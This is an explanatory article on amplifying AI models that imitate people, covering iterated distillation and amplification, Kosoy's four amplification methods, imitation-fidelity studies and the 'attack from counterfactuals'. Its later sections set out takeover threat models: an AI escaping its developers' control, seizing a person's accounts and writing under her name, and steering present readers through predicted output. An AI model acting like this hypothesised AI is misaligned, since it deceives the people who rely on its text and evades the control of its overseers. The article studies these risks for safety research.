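# Amplifying AI models that imitate people: how extra thinking time trades safety for capability

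## What it means to amplify a model that imitates people

An imitator is a machine-learning model trained to output what a particular person or group would output in the same situation. Given an email, for example, it drafts the reply that person would have sent. Imitators interest researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, because copying people looks like a comparatively safe way to get useful work out of a machine. But a copy of a person can do only about as much as the person can. Amplification means any procedure that uses an imitator to get better work than the imitated person would produce unaided in ordinary time. Some of these procedures add far more capability than others, and those seem, roughly, to be the ones most likely to go badly wrong.

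### Why an accurate copy is not enough

Suppose a mathematician could prove a conjecture, but only after about ten years of work. Developers train a model on everything she has written until it imitates her very well, then ask it for a proof. It produces what she would write if someone gave her the problem at lunch and wanted an answer by evening: a few observations, perhaps a special case, and an admission that she is stuck. Better training doesn't help, because even a perfect imitator would only reproduce what she could do in an afternoon, and she couldn't find the proof in that time. She never did the ten years of work, so there is no record of it to train on.

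*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, places this problem on a spectrum of training methods. At one end, developers reward a system for the eventual consequences of its actions and let it search for the behaviour that scores best. Such a system can find strategies that no human would have thought of. But the score is only a proxy for what people care about, and Cotra warns that the best possible result on an almost-right proxy could still be disastrous. Imitation, at the other end, keeps the system within the range of known human behaviour. Cotra notes that this lowers the risk without removing it, but it also severely limits what the system can do.

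In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano argued that nobody can precisely state our real goals for a powerful AI system, and that copying people is no substitute because we want such systems to improve on human abilities. He proposed leaving "good behaviour" undefined and instead defining a transformation that takes a policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) and returns a better one, typically by spending more computation and running the weak policy many times.

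In his example, a question-answering system cannot answer the question of whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Each call to the system only retrieves a fact, and the person chooses the questions and makes the comparison.

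The same trick might work for the mathematician because, as Cotra notes, her imitator can run much faster than a human, and many copies of it can run at once. Suppose it needs one minute to produce what she would produce in a working day. Ten years is about 2,500 working days, so the imitator could produce that many days of her work in under two days. But they would be 2,500 copies of the same first day, each starting from nothing. To get a proof, somebody has to arrange for the days to build on one another.

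### One round, step by step

The best-known arrangement is iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a compact notation for the version that relies purely on imitation. Let M be a model. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. Training then teaches M to imitate Amp(M), and the whole thing repeats. For the mathematician it would go like this:

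1. The first model, M₀, is useless. Its answers are random, so she ignores them, and Amp(M₀) is just her, working alone.
2. Developers train M₁ on the answers she gives in this way. M₁ is an imitator in the plain sense, and on the conjecture it does no better than she would in an afternoon.
3. She now works with M₁. She decides which lemmas would help, sends each one to a separate copy of M₁, reads what comes back, throws out what looks wrong, asks again, and writes up an answer. This is Amp(M₁). It costs more and takes longer than a single call to M₁, and the answer should be better.
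4. Developers collect many questions with the answers that Amp(M₁) gave, and train M₂ to produce those answers directly.

Step 3 is amplification. Step 4 is distillation, which means training a new, faster model to reproduce the output of an amplified system. In symbols, Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amp(Mₙ)). M₂ imitates the mathematician with a staff of assistants, M₃ imitates her with better assistants, and so on.

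In step 4, nobody has the correct answer to train on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that in IDA, the user combines the answers to the simpler questions into a guess at the answer to the hard one, and the next model is trained on that guess in place of the correct answer. If she combines the answers badly, the next model learns from a bad guess.

One reader who commented under Cotra's post suggested a way to count how fast the imitated group grows. The starting model contributes nothing, and the person consults exactly two copies of the current model in each round. M₁ then imitates one person. M₂ imitates a person with two M₁s, so three people. M₃ imitates seven, and in general Mₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. If every member of the group works for one day, twelve rounds come to 4,095 working days, a little over sixteen years. On paper, that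 is enough time for the conjecture. But no member of the group has worked on it for more than a day, and the calculation doesn't show whether sixteen years of work in one-day pieces is worth as much as sixteen years of work by one person. According to Hubinger, with unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would end up as an enormous tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

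Training the model on more examples of what the mathematician does in an afternoon would make it copy that work more accurately. Amplification instead supplies examples of better work than she does in that time, and the model can learn to reproduce them. Distillation will usually lose a little of the improvement, so each round of amplification has to gain more than distillation loses.

A similar loop has already worked very well in Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves, and a search procedure uses those suggestions to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have picked. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose, and the next search starts from the improved network. Cotra uses AlphaGo Zero as her main analogy, with the search as the amplification and the retrained network as the distillation. One important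 difference is that the rules of Go determine who has won, while Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, stress that their method has no such external score. The goal enters only through how the human picks subquestions and combines the answers.

The same three researchers tried the loop on five toy problems, such as applying a scrambling of 64 items up to 64 times and saying where a given item lands, or finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 connections. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on the correct answers. The amplified model learned the tasks almost as quickly, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is decent evidence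 that the loop is stable, which was not obvious because the training targets change whenever the model improves. The results are not evidence that the loop would work with the mathematician, because a hand-written algorithm played the human's part in all five tasks. Christiano and his co-authors say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

### The safety hope, and what it needs

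People accept all this machinery because, if everything works, an amplified imitator writes what people they trust would have written with more time or help. For example, if a mathematician would admit a gap in her proof, the predicted proof marks the gap. Hubinger argues that because the tree consists entirely of humans, and we can control what those humans do, all the intelligent effort in the system should be theirs. He adds that a lot then depends on which humans they are, and that they might follow a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

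The promise holds only if the prediction is faithful, meaning that the model outputs what the mathematician would write and not just something similar. Whether training can produce such a model is a large, separate question. The predicted people also have to remain themselves. A model that predicts what the mathematician would write in ten years is predicting someone who has lived through those years in a world that has also changed. She may have burnt out or adopted views that her present self would find appalling. A hostile AI may also have appeared in that predicted world and taken control of what she writes.

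Faithful imitation does not prevent this second kind of failure. If the most likely future is one in which something else is writing under her name, an excellent imitator would reproduce the impostor's writing, while a poor one might miss the change and produce a harmless imitation of her style.

Cotra's explainer has a similar pair of conditions for IDA. Distillation must preserve alignment, so that the fast model behaves as its overseer would have and acquires no harmful goals. Amplification must also preserve alignment, so that many well-behaved copies still behave well when they work together. A further condition is that at least some human experts can keep becoming more capable with the help of assistants, without any ceiling. She calls these conditions necessary but probably not sufficient, and says that they rely on capabilities nobody yet has. Even the starting point in her example,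 an imitator of nearly human ability, assumed much more powerful imitation learning than existed at the time.

Distillation can also use a reward instead of imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications the amplified system would supply a reward, which the next model would learn to maximize. The reader who did the counting above thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names for the two. The distinction matters because a model that maximizes a reward is back at the risky end of Cotra's spectrum, and its output can no longer be described as what she would have written.

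In the basic form of IDA, a real person takes part in every round and can notice when something looks off. However, to save labour, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict the human's decisions and used it to generate the training data. Even then, the helpers are programs answering questions in the present. With a good enough imitator, we can take a more direct approach and ask the model, without involving the mathematician, what she would write under conditions that let her think more. All the extra work then takes place inside the prediction, and the choice of conditions matters a great deal.

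### Kosoy's four methods

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, listed four such sets of conditions in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 18 March 2021, as something to consider when designing IDA-type systems. On 29 March she followed up on the danger that worried her most, which she called the "attack from counterfactuals", in which a hostile AI that exists only in the predicted world influences the real one through the model's output. She discussed what makes such an attack more or less likely, such as how fast AI systems gain power in the predicted world.

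The first comment is only a few paragraphs long. Kosoy said the idea was probably not very original, but that she had not seen it clearly written down anywhere. The comment contains no theorem or experiment, and she retracted part of it the same day. It is best read as a set of informed intuitions with brief reasons, though the reasons are specific enough to check, unlike those in much of the discussion of this subject.

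She distinguishes objective time from subjective time. Objective time is calendar time in the predicted world, during which everything else in that world also moves on. Subjective time is the total time the predicted people spend thinking, however little calendar time passes. A person ordinarily can't get much subjective time without objective time also passing, but a prediction can include a lot of subjective time and little objective time.

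Amplifying by objective time means predicting the manuscript that the mathematician hands in ten years from now. Amplifying by subjective time means predicting the same week about five hundred times. She starts each run with no memory of the earlier ones, but with the notes she left on her desk in the previous run. Amplifying by probability uses a single week, without notes, and shifts the prediction towards versions of that week in which she reports that she has found a proof. Parallelization fills an organization with copies of her. Some hand out lemmas and others try to prove them, all within roughly the time that one real project would take.

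| Method | What the model predicts | What is gained | Kosoy's first safety ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective time | Output after a long stretch of calendar time | The most capability of the four | Least safe |
| Subjective time | Output of one short period, repeated, with notes handed on | Long total thinking, minus the time spent relearning earlier results | Safer than objective time |
| Probability | Output of one short period, skewed towards reported success | Unusually good outcomes of a short effort | About as safe as subjective time |
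| Parallelization | Joint output of many copies with fixed roles | More hands, if the task divides | Safest (a claim she withdrew) |

In the first version of the comment, the table lists the methods from most to least powerful, and each is at least as safe as the one above it. That version claimed that parallelization, the fourth method, was safer than subjective time, the second, but this claim was later withdrawn. Without it, parallelization is weaker than subjective time and no safer.

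## Predicting what people would conclude after a long time

With amplification by objective time, the model predicts the manuscript that the mathematician would hand in ten years from now. She never does the work, and the predicted manuscript is available as soon as the model has computed it.

More exactly, let t₀ be the present, q the question, and T the length of time she has. Let Y be whatever the users (one person or a whole team) output at the date t₀ + T. The model draws one sample from

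P(Y | the users receive q at t₀).

The next ten years could go in many ways, so this probability is a sum over all the histories h that could fill them:

P(Y | q) = Σₕ P(h | q) × P(Y | h, q).

Each history covers what happens to her and around her. Drawing a sample means picking one history according to its probability and reading what she writes at the end. If she gives up mathematics in 30% of the histories, roughly 30% of the samples will be something like an apology. A developer could draw many samples and keep only those that report a proof, but that is a different method, amplification by probability.

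The model can compute such a prediction by writing out the ten years day by day, adding each predicted day to the context for the next. It can also predict the final manuscript directly, as a language model does when its prompt is a title page dated 2036. This takes much less computation, but the manuscript still has to be one that ten years of work would produce, so the model has to account for the skipped years somehow.

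### Where the strength comes from

Kosoy ranks this method first for capability. She gives her reasons mostly as drawbacks of amplification by subjective time, where people who repeatedly start over spend part of each run reading their old notes and can't write down some of what they knew. The mathematician who works continuously for a decade remembers her earlier work. After a few years on the conjecture, she might feel that one family of approaches is hopeless well before she could say why, and that feeling would guide her work without being written down.

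Her results can also build on one another. A lemma from the third year might suggest a definition in the fifth, and perhaps only someone who had used that definition for two years would notice that it was slightly wrong. IDA's tree of assistants, who each work for a day, may have no way to split up this kind of research.

The predicted world also keeps changing while the mathematician thinks, so she can take on students and read papers that other people publish in 2031. A biologist in her position could run an eighteen-month experiment. Kosoy doesn't list this as a benefit, but it follows from the definition.

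These last benefits are probably worth less than they seem. Nobody actually runs a predicted experiment, so its result can only be the model's guess. Suppose the biologist tests whether a compound slows a disease, and the model gives a 60% chance that it does. In about 40% of the samples, the compound fails. She treats the result as an observation and may spend the next eight years building on it. If the real compound works, those samples may contain years of careful research based on a false result, and nothing in the manuscript would show that the result was false.

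Predicting other people's discoveries has a related problem. A model can easily predict that somebody will have published a useful lemma by 2031, but to predict the text of the proof, it has to find a proof. These problems matter least in mathematics, because people in the present can check a proof. Predicted thought helps less with questions about the physical world, because even ten years of it can only rework the evidence that existed at t₀.

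### Predicting her means predicting her world

In September 2020, six months before she listed the four methods, Kosoy described a possible "imitation plateau" in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her running thread of short posts. During this plateau, imitators would reach roughly human ability while researchers still lacked the ideas needed to build general intelligence directly. Her argument relies on realizability, a concept from learning theory. A target is realizable for a learning algorithm if one of the hypotheses the algorithm considers describes the target exactly. She suggested that with enough computing power, a human mind might become realizable, or near enough in practice, while the world at large stayed far too complicated. An algorithm that works well only on realizable targets could then learn to imitate a person, and the imitated person's reasoning would cope with the complicated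 world.

This is a good reason to favour imitation, but much of the advantage is lost when the prediction covers a long period. To predict an afternoon of her work, the model can treat the world as more or less fixed, since what she writes depends on her, the question and the books on her shelf. Over ten years, her work also depends on her funding, her collaborators, the software that exists by then, and whether there has been a war. The model only samples one plausible history, so it doesn't have to predict these things correctly. But the history has to be plausible in every respect that matters to her work, and the number of such respects grows with T. One of them is whether a hostile AI appears, which is Kosoy's reason for ranking the method least safe.

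The date is also a problem, because all the training data come from before t₀ and the model has never seen a document from 2036. It can extrapolate from how people's work changed over earlier decades, but those patterns may not hold. For example, a model with data up to 2016 might have to predict a mathematician's manuscript for 2026. Her real manuscript might include a lemma she got from a language model, which very little text from 2016 would suggest. Kosoy added that simulating progress goes outside the range of the training data by design, since the point is to get ideas that nobody has had yet.

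### Why longer thought may need more data

Kosoy also suspected that the amount of data an imitator needs grows with the length of coherent thought it has to produce. If developers could record every signal that enters and leaves the mathematician's brain, the outside world would appear in the data as input, and the model would only have to learn how she responds to it. In practice they have only what she wrote. A bad night's sleep or a colleague's remark changes what she writes without appearing in the record. Because the model can't describe the outside world exactly, it needs enough examples for these influences to average out.

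An outside influence also tends to last. A remark on Monday may send her down a wrong path until Friday, in which case those five days are not five independent samples of how she thinks. If the model has to learn episodes that last a week, it gets about one independent example per week, and if they last a decade, one per decade. Kosoy describes this in terms of ergodicity and mixing time. A process is ergodic if its long-run averages don't depend on where it began, and its mixing time is roughly how long the starting point continues to matter. Kosoy says that all existing convergence results for Bayesian algorithms with unrealizable targets require ergodicity. The amount of data they need therefore grows with the mixing time, which here depends on the length of an episode.

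As a rough calculation, suppose the mathematician leaves a complete record of twenty working years, and outside influences disturb each episode equally and independently. Averaging over n episodes then shrinks the effect of those influences by a factor of √n.

| Length of episode | Episodes in twenty years | Outside influence left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| One week | 1,000 | 3.2% |
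| One year | 20 | 22% |
| Ten years | 2 | 71% |

Developers would need four years of records to collect 1,000 episodes if each lasts a day, and ten thousand years if each lasts a decade. They could pool the records of many mathematicians, but the model would then learn what mathematicians in general do in a decade. Those decades would also cover the same few periods of history, so they wouldn't be independent.

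Kosoy says only that the data needs might grow in this way, and her argument concerns what theorists can prove, which is often much more pessimistic than what happens in practice. The model could instead learn how the mathematician gets from one day to the next and chain the days together, without needing a whole decade as an example. But a predicted day that is slightly unlike her leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the data, where the next prediction may be worse. Researchers call this error amplification, and it is unclear how fundamental the problem is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the failures people see in practice probably come from imperfect training, and that next-token prediction has no fundamental limit of this kind. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers the harder case in which no available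 model matches the target, and notes that interactive access to the expert reduces the problem to some extent. In the simplest version, the imitator acts and the expert says what she would have done in the situations it got into, but this won't work here because nobody can ask the mathematician of 2036.

A reader replied to Kosoy that the real shortage was of written reasoning, because most slow, deliberate thought is never recorded. The reader thought a dataset that spelled out this thinking might let a model learn it easily. Kosoy answered that a model trained on streams of thought can't distinguish features that advance the work from those that are just one way of phrasing it, so its task may be harder than the original problem. She also thought developers might have enough data to imitate an average person well before they had enough to imitate a competent AI researcher, because there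 are far fewer such researchers to learn from. Imitating an average person would be enough to automate many jobs, in her view.

### People change in ten years

Even if the model predicts everything correctly and no hostile AI appears, the output may still be bad, because people change. After ten years with one conjecture, the mathematician might be obsessed with a single failed approach, or might no longer care whether her proofs are right. A team that works together for decades could develop its own orthodoxy and stop explaining itself to outsiders. Present-day users trusted the mathematician as she was at t₀, and they have much less reason to trust her after such changes. Kosoy's list doesn't cover this problem.

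The same worry comes up in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy. A modest amount of amplification seems safe. Most people would still trust a friend who thought twice as fast, or who could consult a few copies of himself. It is hard to say what would happen to a friend who thought a hundred times as fast. He would do a century of thinking in a year, which is more than most people do in a lifetime. One suggestion is to increase the speed in small steps, from twofold to fivefold and eventually to a hundredfold, and to establish at each step that the system is still trustworthy.

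With objective time, the first steps are easy to check. Developers can predict what the mathematician will write in a month, wait a month and compare. Once T reaches ten years, the comparison also takes ten years, which defeats the purpose of predicting. Developers would instead have to judge the predicted manuscript by reading it, which is hard because views that changed through learning can look a lot like views that went astray. If the mathematician of 2036 reports that the conjecture was never worth proving, she may be right, or she may have gone astray. Predicting yearly letters from her would help somewhat, since readers could look for the first one they can't follow. But by then she might have learned to write what her readers want to hear.

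### How well models imitate particular people today

The most encouraging figures come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave the model one person's interview and survey answers, held back the answer they wanted to predict, and told it to respond as that person. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, the model matched the person's answer 72.8% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer scores 59.3%, so the model covers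 about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency. In the economic games, the model predicted no better with the interviews and surveys than with basic facts such as age and politics.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of personalities, discusses an earlier version of these results and points out that they concern questionnaires and tasks and do not track people over time. The model only has to predict what the person is like around the time of the interview.

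Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much weaker result with new kinds of question. They built a "digital twin" of each person by prompting a language model with that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the same people, with 164 outcomes that included willingness to share a news article and the likelihood of applying for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and models given no personal information scored 0.734. For a typical outcome, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.20. The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the unfamiliar questions in this one are closer to what amplification requires.

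The kind of error matters as much as its size. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested twins based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now old model, on 12 behavioural tasks. In one task, a change of framing shifted people's answers by 0.761 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.941, so the twins got the average effect roughly right. But among people who saw the same framing, the correlation between each person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the tasks was 0.028. In effect, these twins imitate people in general. An imitator of mathematicians in general is not much use if a proof depends on one mathematician's unusual idea, and imitating people in general defeats the purpose of choosing someone trustworthy to imitate. In a further test with six models, newer models and richer personal information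 improved some measures but did not reliably make the twins a substitute for human data.

Data on behaviour over time are scarcer. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of logs from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Given a user's history and current situation, a model had to predict what the user did next, such as whether they liked a video or what they wrote to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, against 56.11 for human annotators on a sample of the tasks. A user's own history clearly helped, since replacing it with somebody else's lowered one model's ability to tell which actions would happen from 0.67 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. But longer histories, up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), did not consistently help. The simulated users were also too alike. Behaviour varied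 about 0.29 times as much within one person as between people in the real data, compared with 0.7 to 0.87 times for the simulated users.

In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed an office for one work week, then had language models simulate five of the people for eight hours at a time, choosing among six activities such as using a computer or having a meal. All six methods they tried produced days that varied less than the real person's days. On their measure of how much two days of the same person differ, real people averaged 0.097 and the simulations between 0.018 and 0.064. The two methods that used statistics from each person's real week matched the overall division of time almost exactly, but they produced the most uniform days and switched activities more than twice as often as the real people. Five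 people in one office is a tiny sample. They also warn that a simulator that matches recorded behaviour may fail when conditions change, and spending a decade on one conjecture would be a large change for almost anyone.

Some evidence suggests that simulated people change too little. Chen and colleagues measured how much a person's set of interests differs from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real users averaged 0.63, while the characters in a synthetic dataset of long conversations averaged 0.17. The two datasets record different activities, so the comparison is loose. If the pattern is general, a simulated mathematician would change much less than the real one, and human drift would look like a smaller problem than it is. *E2SIM* (2026) proposes a simulator meant to fix this by giving its characters changing goals and knowledge, so that they develop instead of repeating the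 same routines. But it starts from written scenarios, so its results can't be compared with a real person's later life.

This evidence falls far short of testing ten years of predicted thought. Chen's logs span three months, but the models always had the user's real history up to the moment of prediction. The longest any of these models had to continue a real person's behaviour from its own earlier output was one eight-hour day, and the mathematician's ten years contain about 2,500 such days. Researchers could try a more direct test by training a model only on text from before 2016 and comparing its predictions with what particular mathematicians wrote in 2026. That would still test only one decade, and the predicted date would already be in the past.

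## How a hostile AI in a predicted future could reach the present

Suppose imitation improves until the model predicts the mathematician's next ten years perfectly. In one of the histories it could sample, a company trains a powerful AI system in 2031. The system escapes its developers' control in 2033, and a year later it has access to her accounts and files and can write in her style. The manuscript dated 2036 carries her name, but the AI wrote it. If the model samples this history, it outputs that manuscript in 2026, and people can then read text composed by an AI that does not exist yet and perhaps never will.

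This is Kosoy's attack from counterfactuals. She describes it in a few sentences, and splitting it into premises makes it easier to see where it might fail:

1. The model predicts the world around the user as well as the user.
2. The predicted world may contain a malign AI (one that works against the interests of the people being predicted) that controls the user's output.
3. An accurate model reproduces what that AI would write.
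4. What the AI writes would do harm in the real present.
5. People in the present act on it.

None of these premises requires a fault in the model, so even an honest, perfectly accurate predictor would be vulnerable to the attack. Some better-known worries do require a fault. A hostile predictor might distort its answers on purpose. A predictor might also wrongly conclude that its training data come from a simulation, and predict whatever the simulation's owners would do next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this anthropic capture.

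Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to separate, because an honest forecast that a share price will fall can cause the sell-off that makes it true, but only if people see the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses AI systems that only answer questions, including one that answers as if nobody will read the answer. Answering this way removes the self-fulfilling element, but the hostile AI would still be the author of the 2036 manuscript.

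Much of the debate about whether imitation is safe also doesn't cover this attack. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think those arguments are mistaken. This attack isn't among the six, so it needs a separate answer.

### Does the model predict her world?

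Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a highly capable model would learn the mathematician alone and leave out the rest of the world, because human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment. They don't expect a model to represent the whole world perfectly. It would probably represent her immediate surroundings in more detail than distant things that hardly affect her. That doesn't help much here, because an AI that writes under her name affects the text about as directly as anything could.

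The model might also never predict the future. If all its training text comes from before 2026, it might treat a page dated 2036 as something written in 2026, such as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of their time did this. They asked an early GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it didn't reject an article for describing snow in New York in July. This is weak evidence, and the model is long out of date. Training doesn't settle the matter either. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that predictors that fit the same historical data can differ in whether they predict the real world or a counterfactual one.

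A model that predicts only text written up to 2026 avoids the AI of 2034, but it also can't supply ten years of future research. Developers who want that research would have to train the model to predict later text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the model its training text in date order, so that it always has to predict what comes next. Another option is to label each text with its date and web address, so that users can ask for a page that really comes from the future. If either works, the first premise holds in full.

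### Does the prediction add any risk?

One could object that the attack adds nothing to a danger we already face. If malign AI is unlikely by 2036, the manuscript is probably the mathematician's own. If it is likely, we may have worse problems than a bad manuscript. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about their own proposal. Predicting such futures is safe only if we were already going to be safe, so it doesn't seem to lower the overall risk on its own.

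Sampling a manuscript from a predicted 2036 could raise the risk. Suppose a malign AI takes over before 2036 in 10% of possible futures, the model can't tell which future the real world will follow, and a contaminated manuscript does as much damage as a takeover. Without the prediction, the world has a 90% chance of reaching 2036 safely. With one sample, the manuscript must be clean too, so the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A bad sample would also do its damage up to ten years earlier, before anybody had time to build defences. Good research from clean samples might reduce the danger by more than the sampling adds.

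The second premise also requires only that the AI control the output of one person or team, not that it conquer the world. An assistant that drafts the mathematician's papers and slants them in ways she doesn't notice would be enough.

A shorter prediction doesn't necessarily keep out the influence of later AIs. Suppose the takeover comes in 2044, well beyond the reach of a ten-year prediction made in 2026. In the predicted 2035, the mathematician asks her own ten-year predictor for help, and it returns a manuscript the AI wrote in 2045. She builds on it and hands in her work in 2036, so the AI's ideas reach 2026 in two steps. Hubinger and colleagues think predicted worlds will probably contain people who query predictive models, since people already plan to do so.

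### Asking for better work makes an AI author more likely

Hubinger and colleagues identify the same danger from a different premise. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that people collect from the internet. A prompt then works like an observation, from which the model infers what sort of world would contain a text that begins this way. It continues the text to fit that world.

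Researchers hoped to get alignment research out of a model by having it predict human researchers. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, which is what an article with that title would probably say. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced a report that claimed to present a full solution. The report didn't contain one, but the change in output shows why users would keep describing more impressive documents in their prompts.

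An impressive document could have been written by a human or an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, asking for better research makes the model more likely to predict that an AI wrote it.

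Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let m be the probability that the predicted world contains a malign AI that would produce the requested document, and h the probability that people would produce it if there were no such AI. Given that the document exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

m / (m + (1 − m) × h).

With m at 0.1%, this gives:

| Chance that people would produce the document (h) | Chance that the AI wrote it |
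|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

The AI becomes the more likely author once the request is less probable than the AI itself. Hubinger and colleagues assume that almost any malign superintelligence would produce the document, because it could work out what users would ask for and arrange the world to match. This assumption favors the attacker. If only one such AI in a hundred did this, m would fall to 0.001%, and the even odds would move to the last row. The model might also attribute a surprising document to a less alarming cause, such as a world in which alignment research began earlier and is further along.

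In Kosoy's account of objective time, the danger depends on the date requested. A request for whatever the mathematician writes in 2036 carries the ordinary chance of a takeover by then. A request for a proof dated 2036 adds the effect shown in the table. Asking for a full solution to alignment would be dangerous even if it were dated today, which leaves no time for anyone to build a malign AI. People are so unlikely to have solved the problem today that the model may assign a higher probability to a hidden AI already existing. For later dates, a less surprising request is enough, because powerful AIs are more likely to exist by then.

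According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model can predict text by a malign superintelligence even if its training data contain none. A good predictor always gives some probability to such a superintelligence existing, and an improbable request raises that probability. They therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligences before any real ones appear.

### AI-written text in the human record

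An early GPT-3.5 model showed a small hint of this problem. Hubinger and colleagues had it write an article called "The future of AI", and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they asked about the author at the start of the text, it named somebody called Sophia. The model may have detected machine-like features in its own prose, but its developers had also fine-tuned it, which could have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

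Since then, AI-written text has become common on the internet. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. About 10% showed signs that an AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford estimated that by mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were at least partly AI-generated.

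The figure of a third is uncertain, partly because only 10% to 15% of the pages state a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also makes mistakes. In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 1.1% of .com pages, probably mostly in error. By early 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, and that 1% is too close to the error rate to show much. For a model that imitates a university mathematician, the relevant share may be far below a third.

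A model that learns to continue "a web page somebody published in 2026" now learns partly to continue text written by AIs. Nearly all of this text is presumably harmless, and people asked for most of it. Its existence is evidence for one narrow part of the argument, that a predictor of supposedly human output will predict an AI if an AI actually produces that output.

Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. If some AI text gets through, a rule of never predicting AI text no longer fits the data. Even with perfectly clean data, a malign AI could persuade or deceive people into writing what it wants, and the text would then count as human-written.

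### Can a model write what a cleverer AI would write?

The third premise seems to require a model to reproduce the thoughts of something much smarter than itself. In a comment under abramdemski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Linda Linsefors suggested that people rarely fall under the control of imagined enemies because nobody can simulate someone smarter than themselves, and people can defend against anyone they can simulate. If the same is true of models, a model of roughly human ability couldn't produce a superintelligence's manuscript.

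abramdemski replied that people can pick up the general flow of someone's arguments, produce those arguments themselves later, and be convinced by them. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar comparison. Imagine a human researcher who does his honest best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. He is no superintelligence, but it would still be very unwise to follow his advice.

Linsefors's point limits the damage, since the model's guess would serve the AI's purpose without all of the AI's skill. But users can't count on the model being too weak to deceive them, because a model that can predict ten years of original mathematics can presumably also write a good deception.

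In another comment in the same discussion, John Wentworth explains why more accuracy doesn't help. He imagines a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate others through their predictions of him. If a model predicts him correctly, he controls the prediction. He loses that control only if the model's answer doesn't depend on what he would really do, which makes the prediction useless. Wentworth argues that the problem is the question we asked the model, because even a perfect answer to it would be bad.

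The users want the mathematician's own work, and an accurate prediction of her manuscript was only a way to get it. If an AI would write the manuscript instead, an accurate prediction no longer gives them her work. It is hard to see how to train a model to predict what she would have written herself, because nobody has examples of what people would have written if an AI had not interfered.

### Why would the AI aim at our world?

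The fourth premise is probably the hardest to believe. In the opening example, the AI has controlled the mathematician's output since 2034, and 2026 is ten years in its past. Nothing it writes can change that past, so it seems strange that it would try to deceive readers in 2026.

A hostile AI in the predicted future may find records showing that in 2026 a laboratory planned to have a model predict the manuscript the AI is writing. It could conclude that in some version of 2026, people read whatever the model predicts the AI will write, which could give it a motive to write something harmful. If the model predicts that such an AI would write a harmful manuscript, the model outputs that harmful text in 2026, without any message travelling back in time.

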